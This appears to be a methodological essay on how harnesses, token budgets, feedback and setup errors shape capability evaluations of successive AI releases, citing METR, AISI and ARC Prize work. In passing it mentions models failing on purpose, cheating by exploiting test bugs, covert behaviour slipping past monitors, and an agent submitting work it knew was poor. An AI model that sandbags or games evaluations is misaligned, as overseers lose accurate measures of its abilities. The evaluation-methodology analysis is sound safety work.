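METR's evaluation of o1-preview in September 2024 is an early example of testing a new model in a harness built for earlier ones. A little work on the harness produced substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had tested for only six days, so its scores probably reflected some failures that a few more weeks of work would have removed.

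Pimpale and colleagues (2025), whose work Starace summarises, found a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. If an evaluator had tested one release with low effort and its successor with high effort, the score could have risen by 29 points without any change in the model. This result covers only one model on one benchmark, and other models may gain much less.

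Testing effort was uneven even in the paper that established the time horizon as a measure. According to Starace, its limitations appendix reports two to three engineer-weeks of harness tuning for two of the models and lighter elicitation for the others. The appendix says that good elicitation can make a very large difference and treats the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, but lower bounds on two horizons don't set a lower bound on the difference between them.

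Unequal tuning matters more when comparing consecutive releases than when measuring a long-term trend. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings. If extra tuning doubled one model's horizon, a comparison with the release just before it would be off by about seven months of progress, which could be the whole apparent improvement, while the six-year trend would hardly change.

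### Three harnesses on the same questions

Starace tested the effect of the harness directly on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times with each of three harnesses. The first harness was ReAct. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, which Starace modelled loosely on Triframe, has the model break the task into parts, carry them out and review its progress, each as a separate role. The third, planner-then-executor, has the model write a complete plan without using any tools, then carry it out in a new conversation.

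The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points. A software defect interrupted some of the runs with Anthropic's models, so the results depend on whether those runs are included.

| Model | Level 1, without interrupted runs | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, without interrupted runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
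| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The defect was also a kind of mismatch, between Anthropic's service and the published software library. The service sometimes returned a web-fetching error code that the library could not read, and the run failed. This happened mostly to Opus and Sonnet on the harder questions, in the two harnesses with a planning stage. If every interrupted run counts as a wrong answer, the gap for Opus at Level 2 is 14 points. If those runs are excluded, the gap is 28 points, with 84% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% for ReAct.

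Starace prefers the higher figure, which is right only if the interrupted runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. That seems optimistic, since questions that sent the model to troublesome web pages may have been harder than average. The lower figure is right only if all the interrupted runs would have failed, which is surely too pessimistic. The true gap is probably in between.

It is also unclear how much of that gap came from the harness's structure. The ReAct runs had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. With both levels pooled, Opus gained about the same amount from each of these two harnesses, so the tools they shared may explain much of the improvement over ReAct.

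Comparing the two harnesses that have the same tools avoids this problem and still shows large effects. Gemini got its best result with planner-then-executor, scoring 86% on the harder questions, compared with 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Haiku scored only 23% with planner-then-executor on the easier questions, clearly below its score with either of the other harnesses.

The study's original plan was to test the models with reasoning on, but Starace ran everything with it off because costs were unpredictable in pilot runs. This may have enlarged the gaps, because a separate planning stage should help a model most when it can't reason at length before acting. Evaluators normally test frontier models with reasoning on.

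Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, with the interrupted runs left out, the three Claude models fit this prediction, with the gap falling from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gap doesn't fall, and Opus has the largest of the five models. The statistical test, which pools both levels, rejected the prediction. Opus's gap on the easier questions may be small because it already scored 83% on them with ReAct, which left little room to improve. A strong model may cope with any harness on tasks well within its ability but need a good one near its limit, where tests for dangerous capabilities are usually aimed.

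The choice of harness could reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on the harder questions with its best harness and about 76% with ReAct, where it beat Opus by about 20 points. With Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus led by about 6 points if the interrupted runs are excluded, but trailed if they count as wrong. Such reversals may be uncommon. Starace cites work by Ndzomga (2026) on 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which changing the harness made absolute scores hard to predict but left the order of the models stable.

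### Two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed, and 100% means the agent was at least as efficient as people on every level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has tested recent models with two harnesses, and the results illustrate how a measured gain can depend on the setup.

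GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this low score to how the official harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

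OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. It reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted the settings as legitimate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would allow general-purpose settings that are open to all users, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

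ARC Prize has since published results for both approaches. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and passes on only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the more precise list in its *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra.

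| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% | 37.25 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gain between releases | 7.6 points | 0.05 points | |

(The launch figure for GPT-6 Astra was 99.9%, which would make the gain 0.1.) The newer model therefore improved by 7.6 points with the standard harness but by almost nothing with the adapter. If the adapter is the reference elicitation, the standard harness falls short by 37.25 points for the older model and 29.7 for the newer one. Nearly all of the 7.6-point gain then comes from this gap shrinking, as the newer model became better at playing with a poor memory. That is a real improvement, perhaps in choosing which notes to keep, but it may be a poor guide to how the model performs in products that preserve its reasoning.

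The adapter's result is even weaker evidence of progress, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored so close to the top of the scale that GPT-6.2 Astra could improve on it by only 0.05 points, however much more capable it was. The difference between the two models' scores is also smaller than the variation between settings. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with the best result at the "high" level. At the maximum level, the adapter raised the score by 35.9 points, from 62.7% on the standard harness to 98.6%.

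A ceiling can also make a harness look less important than it is, because two models with perfect scores look equal even if their abilities differ. Scores on the standard harness are further from the ceiling and can still show differences between these models, although they partly reflect how well each model copes without its earlier reasoning. A better comparison would use the adapter on harder games.

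Confusing the two harnesses greatly exaggerated the progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the new model's 99.9% score, achieved with the adapter, near the top. Many outlets compared this with the older model's 7.8% on the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Of the apparent 92.1-point gain, 54.9 points were on the standard harness and 37.2 came from switching to the adapter. Even the 54.9-point gain is a huge improvement in two months.

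A more specialised harness could have made the older model look nearly as good as the newer one. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happens in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness. They reran games with low scores and kept the better result, which raised the score by an unknown amount.

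The same model scored 13%, 38% or 95% on the same public games. All three scores reflect something it could do, but with the specialised harness, the researchers had supplied the method for working out the rules, which is much of what the benchmark is supposed to test. That is a fair reason to exclude the result from a league table, but a weaker reason to ignore it in a safety evaluation, which may need to establish what a model could do if someone gave it that method or it came up with the method itself.

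The harness also affects comparisons between developers. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. In ARC Prize's main list, which appears to use adapter results where they exist, Fable 5.2 scores 97.72% and is slightly behind Astra. For tests of scheming ability, the adapter seems the better starting point because it is closer to how people will use the model. An AI working inside a company would probably keep its memory.

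### When a different harness made little difference

METR has some contrary evidence. Critics had suggested that its time horizons were too low because it used ReAct and Triframe instead of the developers' own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised these products for their own models and given them much more detailed prompts, including instructions to keep to-do lists on long tasks. Codex is otherwise a simple loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start additional agents to search code or plan next steps.

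In February 2026, METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the data, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also found no major improvement from the developers' products.

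METR looked for technical reasons why the products might have done badly. It read transcripts from tasks where the products fell far behind and rescored answers that the scoring code had wrongly rejected. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it approached its token budget, so METR quadrupled the budget, but the time horizon barely changed. The remaining mistakes partly reflected how the products are designed to work. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher wondered whether the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its to-do list.

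This is good evidence that an evaluator can get a reasonable result on software tasks without the developer's own product, but it doesn't rule out moderate differences. The researcher thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might help the products somewhat. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might also have done better in Codex than the ordinary model did, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would equal about seven months of progress on the long-run trend.

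The curve behind the time horizon allows a rough comparison with the GAIA results. If a better harness raises the success rate on tasks of a given length from p₁ to p₂, the time horizon grows by a factor of

h₂ / h₁ = exp((L(p₂) − L(p₁)) / β), with L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

When the horizon at 80% reliability is a fifth of the horizon at 50%, β is about 0.86. The lower estimate for Opus 4.7 on GAIA, a rise from 56% to 70%, would then correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. The higher estimate, a rise from 56% to 84%, would correspond to a roughly fivefold increase. GAIA questions are not METR's tasks, so this is only a conversion between two scales. But it suggests that METR's result conflicts with the higher estimate much more than with the lower one. METR would probably have noticed a fivefold difference, but a difference well short of a doubling could have been indistinguishable from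 noise.

METR also compared harnesses that were all reasonably good. It had used ReAct and Triframe for some time, and gave each model whichever of these defaults seemed to suit it better. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, by contrast, discarded reasoning that the model needed. On a software task, an agent that loses part of the conversation can often reread its files or notes it saved there. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness has only the notes it carries forward, so losing its reasoning hurts its performance more.

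The findings are compatible if improving a harness helps a lot until the model has the memory, tools and time the task requires, and much less after that. This would explain why quick repairs helped o1-preview so much and why Anthropic's work on Claude Code gave it no clear advantage over a simple loop. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Haiku's performance collapsed with planner-then-executor but was much better with another harness that had the same tools.

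A direct test would be to run the same models with ReAct on both METR's tasks and ARC-AGI-3, with and without their earlier reasoning. If removing the reasoning lowered scores only on ARC-AGI-3's games, the difference would lie mainly in the tasks. If it lowered scores on both, METR's default harnesses would already have been good enough. Until someone runs this test, an evaluator with a few days would do better to read failed transcripts for missing tools and lost memory than to build a more elaborate harness.

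## Token budgets, running time and repeated attempts

Even with a suitable harness, an agent can fail because its run ended too soon. Evaluators limit an agent's tokens, running time, submitted answers or turns, where a turn is one reply from the model plus the harness's response. A run that reaches the limit without a correct answer counts as a failure, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that needed another hour from one that would never have solved the task.

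A turn limit disadvantages models that work in many small steps, and a time limit disadvantages models that their developers serve slowly. Token limits often count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and the harness resends the whole conversation with every request, so a budget of millions of tokens allows much less work than it seems to. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 100 turns, but the model has processed about 10 million.

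Until late 2025, larger token budgets often made little difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on work by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular, explains that many earlier models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was usual in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A limit of one million tokens doesn't affect the score of a model that gets permanently stuck after half a million, but it lowers the score of a model that would have noticed its mistake, started again and solved the task later.

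### Six models with the same harness

In June, AISI followed this with a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). (Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to during training.) It tested three successive releases from each of two developers: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six models had the same prompts, budgets and simple ReAct harness.

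The five main benchmarks cover command-line work (TerminalBench), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam). Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. Once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary so that the agent could continue.

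Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, the harness reported whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if another language model judged that the agent was repeating itself. Across 398 tasks, this makes 23,880 runs.

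The study also reuses AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. Ten models attempted these with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens per run. All these runs included feedback on success.

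### Success as a curve

McFadyen and colleagues report success as a curve over the number of tokens used:

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

N is the number of runs. For a pass-or-fail task, sᵢ is 1 if run i ever produced a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first produced one. The last factor is 1 if κᵢ ≤ t and 0 otherwise. S(t) is therefore the share of runs that solved the task within t tokens. One set of long runs is enough to calculate the score at every smaller budget.

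To estimate whether a curve is still rising when the budget T runs out, the study looks at the last doubling:

g = (S(T) − S(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model has solved 40% of its runs by 5 million tokens and 43% by 10 million. Its growth at the cap is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. If that rate continued, the model would reach 53% at 100 million tokens, though curves often flatten.

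The study treats growth below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak. This strict standard is equivalent to a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes in 500 runs exceed it. Plateaus on FrontierMath are uncertain because the study includes only 12 of its tasks, so a single late success in 60 runs gives a growth rate of 5.5.

By this measure, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the cap. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

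### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares the study's budgets with those typical of published evaluations. The ± figures show the spread across models around the average gain. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Study's budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
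| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the token budget rose by only about a third. Relative to that increase, scores grew almost as fast as on FrontierMath. The 7.3 million figure is also an estimate of how many tokens models use in 3.3 hours, the longest time the benchmark allows for any task. The median task has a limit of 15 minutes, so ordinary evaluations may miss considerably more than 1.3 points. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench do look flat with this harness.

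When comparing releases, the spread between models matters more than the average, because a shortfall cancels out only if all models share it. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is nearly as large as the gain. The pattern by age is clearest on FrontierMath, where Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early while the later models generally kept improving.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

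A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one can't, by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens or by solving them more often. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs on tasks within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed.

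The study estimates each change with a regression on release date that accounts for task difficulty. Converted to everyday units, its estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest are:

| Benchmark | Reach, points | Tokens per solution | Reliability, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| Capture the flag | +49 | 75% fewer | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | 33% fewer | +15 |
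| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | 49% fewer | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | 19% fewer | +10 |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, but token savings were less consistent. These savings are hard to compare across models because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. When the study used only tasks that every model could solve, the saving on the capture-the-flag tasks fell from 75% to 60%. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July post on the same research, notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

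A token limit can make greater efficiency look like a new ability. Suppose an older model needs 3 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 750,000. With a limit of 1 million, only the newer model succeeds, but with a limit of 10 million, both do. The same 1 million limit can hide a real gain in reach on other tasks, because those that only the newer model can solve may take more tokens than the limit allows, so both models fail.

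### Two curves that meet at one million tokens

Suppose two hypothetical models have these success rates:

| Model | 500,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 39% | 40% | 43% |
| Newer | 33% | 40% | 63% |

An evaluator who stopped at 500,000 tokens would conclude that the newer model was slightly worse. At 1 million, the two would look equal, and at 10 million the newer one would lead by 20 points. If the reference elicitation allows 10 million tokens, giving both models the same budget of 1 million leaves an elicitation gap of 3 points for the older model and 23 for the newer one.

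If a developer's safety argument required the model to stay below 50%, the evaluator with 1 million tokens would extend that argument to the new release, and the evaluator with 10 million would not. At 1 million tokens, the older model's score is rising by about 3 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the newer model's by about 23. An evaluator who plotted the curves would see, even from the shorter runs, that the tie was unlikely to last.

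AISI's time horizons for cybersecurity show a similar effect with real models. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understates what frontier models can do. In July, it recalculated horizons at 80% reliability with 50 million tokens. The estimate at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

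The direction of this result is convincing, but the size is less certain. In May, the longest task in the set was 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours probably relies on extending the fitted curve past the data. The 2.5 million token limit also hides some ability, but AISI had warned that without it, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. Harder tasks would solve both problems, if evaluators could produce them fast enough.

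A fixed token limit restricts agents most on longer tasks. AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, needed at least 30 million tokens. If time horizons double every few months and the token limit stays the same, the limit will exclude a growing share of the tasks that would show the newest model's progress.

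### Second attempts and feedback

The number of answers an agent may submit also affects its score. Between the first submission and the best result, scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, and amounts in between on the other three benchmarks. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where later submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but had no statistically clear effect on eventual success on the remaining three.

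An agent doing a real task can often run code to see whether it works, but no one is there to confirm its answer to an open research question. McFadyen and colleagues accept that their feedback is most realistic where an external check already exists. Assuming that feedback is available is particularly generous for covert behaviour, because an agent that fails to get something past a monitor may not get another chance.

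The study also scores generously, counting a task as solved if any submission was correct, even in runs without feedback and even if the agent later replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered success on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The findings about larger budgets and separate attempts didn't change, which suggests the generous scoring inflates the scores more than it distorts those comparisons.

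An evaluator can also split a budget into several short runs instead of using it all on one long run. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the same total into ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On average, this raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where each run needs time to make progress.

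On all five benchmarks, newer models benefited less from splitting the token budget into short runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A team that uses many short attempts will therefore tend to measure a smaller difference between generations than a team that runs each agent for longer, even if both use the same number of tokens.

### When a larger budget does little

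Not every test shows the growth that AISI found. In the harness comparison described earlier, METR (2026) raised Opus 4.5's budget to 32 million tokens and saw almost no change in its time horizon. AISI cited METR's work as a sign that growth at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks. One reason may be that a capture-the-flag agent can keep trying different attacks and can detect when it has found the flag, whereas a software agent may mistake a faulty program for a finished one and submit it.

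*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period it examines, and that larger models gain more per token on long, difficult tasks. This fits AISI's main argument, since performance can level off for every model but do so at a higher token count for newer ones.

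Very long runs can be a poor use of tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studies open-ended tasks in which agents can keep improving a solution. Long runs made strong early gains but eventually did worse than fresh attempts using the same number of tokens. A single run may therefore level off before reaching the limit of what the model can do.

Some agents stop long before they reach any limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff, joelbkr gives the example of PostTrainBench, which allows agents ten hours to improve a small language model. Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. Doubling the time limit would not help these agents, but a prompt telling them to use the remaining time might.

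The UK study has a related weakness. Without feedback, about 94% of FrontierMath runs ended because the agent was repeating its answer, and only about 6% because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, a third of runs ran out of tokens. A harness that steered agents towards new ideas could therefore change both the FrontierMath plateaus and the apparent value of extra tokens. The study used only one harness, and the previous section's results give good reason to think others would produce different curves.

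Its samples are also small, with at most 100 tasks per benchmark and three releases per developer in the main experiment. The 12 FrontierMath problems are public, so newer models may have seen them in training, which would exaggerate the gains between generations. The finding that budgets affect releases unequally seems solid, but the newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so the size of the effect for later models such as GPT-6 Astra is unknown.

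### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal time

Giving two releases "the same budget" can mean the same number of tokens, amount of money or number of hours, and these can favour different models. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms that break large problems into smaller ones, recorded both tokens and working time. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.47, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The Luna models used more than twice the tokens of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they would reach a shared token limit sooner.

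Giving each model the same token budget is the most practical way to equalize testing effort when measuring a change in the model. The evaluator can set the budget exactly, and it doesn't depend on how busy the developer's computers are. Token counts are not perfectly comparable, because developers differ in how they divide text into tokens and how they count hidden reasoning and text stored from earlier requests. A token from a large model also takes more computing power than one from a small model.

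Comparing models at equal cost measures what someone could achieve with a given amount of money. Suppose the older model costs $5 per million tokens and the newer one $1. A $10 budget buys 2 million tokens from the older model and 10 million from the newer one, so part of any improvement comes from the price cut. The price cut changes what a criminal or a company can afford, but not what the model can do with the same number of tokens. In a July note on capability metrics, METR (2026) says that spending should include everything the agent uses, such as the cost of running experiments, and not only the model's tokens.

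AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a token budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that fail. Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone buying useful work, but it could be a mistake when testing for a dangerous ability, because a success that costs more than average still shows that the model has the ability. Larger budgets are often affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five runs of all 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost roughly $3,600 per model. During pre-release access, rate limits may be a bigger obstacle than money.

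A time limit is the least reliable of the three for comparing models. If one service produces 50 tokens a second and another 150, a 15-minute limit allows at most 45,000 output tokens from the first and 135,000 from the second. The developer could change those speeds without altering the model. METR doesn't report how long agents take on its tasks because the time varies so much with the provider and setup. Time limits make more sense when speed is part of the threat, for example if an attacker has to finish before defenders respond. Even then, evaluators should exclude delays that come only from their own access, as *DecompGym* does with waits caused by providers' usage limits.

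Another approach is to give each model a large enough budget for its score to plateau, even if the budgets differ. METR gave GPT-5 16 million tokens and Opus 4.5 8 million. If both models' scores have levelled off within those budgets, the difference hardly matters. METR checks this by plotting the score an agent would have had at each number of tokens if every run still unfinished at that point counted as a failure. A sudden rise at the end can mean that agents are rushing to submit before they run out of tokens. This approach fails when scores don't plateau, as with the ten models still improving on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks.

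An agent's performance can also depend on whether it knows its budget. A person with a week to finish a project will plan differently from one with a day, and METR argues that agents should ideally know their limit too. This complicates the use of the curve S(t) to estimate scores at smaller budgets. An agent with 10 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, whereas it might have gone straight for an answer if it had known it had only 1 million. Its score after the first million tokens of the longer run would then understate what it could do with a budget of 1 million. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is. An evaluator could check directly with a few runs at each budget.

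A single limit for every task also becomes more restrictive as models take on longer work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because a task is larger from spending more relative to what a human would cost. Evaluators could therefore set each task's budget as a fraction of the cost of human labour. There may be plenty of room to raise budgets. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in 2025, METR's David Rein estimated that a limit of about 8 million tokens was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert to do the longer tasks.

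For comparing releases, McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets over a large shared range, which is the best default. The range should extend to the budget an agent would have in actual use, which could be very large for an agent doing research inside an AI company. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* similarly proposes that companies' safety frameworks account for realistic high-compute use. Evaluators who record tokens, cost and time for every run can replot the same results to answer different questions. Published evaluations rarely allow this. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no cost limit.

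## Deciding which results count when time is short

After the runs finish, evaluators have to decide which results to believe. A run may have failed because the task was broken or the model failed on purpose. It may have succeeded because a mistake made the task easier or the model cheated. If evaluators miss these cases, false failures make the score too low and false successes make it too high. Evaluators do most of this checking at the end of the access window, when they have the least time for it.

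### Failures that the test caused

Some tasks are impossible for an agent because they assume a tool it doesn't have or give ambiguous instructions. Evaluators find these tasks by reading transcripts of failed runs. When METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of about 28%.

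METR then recalculated GPT-5's horizon without the same tasks, and that horizon also rose by about 28%. The faults had lowered both models' scores but had hardly affected the comparison. If METR had corrected only the newer model's score, its lead over GPT-5 would have grown from 18% to 52%.

Reading only failed runs introduces its own bias, as METR acknowledges. A reviewer who looks for reasons to excuse failures can only raise the score, and will not notice a task that was accidentally too easy.

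METR saved time by reviewing failed runs from an earlier checkpoint before it had the final one. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR which checkpoint was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. That left METR only two days to collect its main results before it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.

### Setup errors that help the model

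The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) erred in the opposite direction when it tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the models had to break into. It is AISI's hardest cyber range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security than the institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

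*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

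GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage. Thesis9 says "the models" had the extra access and makes no exception for Sol, though it doesn't explicitly say Sol had it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) calls Sol the control model, which also suggests equal conditions. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, can't be compared directly because AISI has so far tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy.

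If Sol did have the extra access, the error can't explain why it failed and the Astra models succeeded. The error may still have affected how much difference the test showed between the models, because all three might have failed if they had started from outside the network. Sol's failures aren't conclusive either, since AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

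The range provides little evidence about progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The older model solved it in all 11 completed runs and the newer one in all 12, so neither could score higher. The median cost of a solution fell from $429 to $168, but that reflects efficiency rather than a higher success rate.

Testers can look for this kind of error before the first run by comparing what the agent can reach with the design. On a small network, that should take hours. If they find the error after testing, they may have to repeat all the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution took 5 hours 18 minutes, so 12 runs at that speed would take almost 64 hours one after another, though testers could run several copies of the network at once.

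OpenAI has described another misconfiguration, at the security company Irregular. Irregular meant to run capture-the-flag tests without internet access, but the models could reach the public internet. An agent might find tools or solutions there that the test's designers assumed it wouldn't have. If an evaluator made this mistake for only one of two releases, that release could look more capable for reasons unrelated to the model.

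### Successes that come from cheating

METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. METR usually counts clear cases of cheating as failures.

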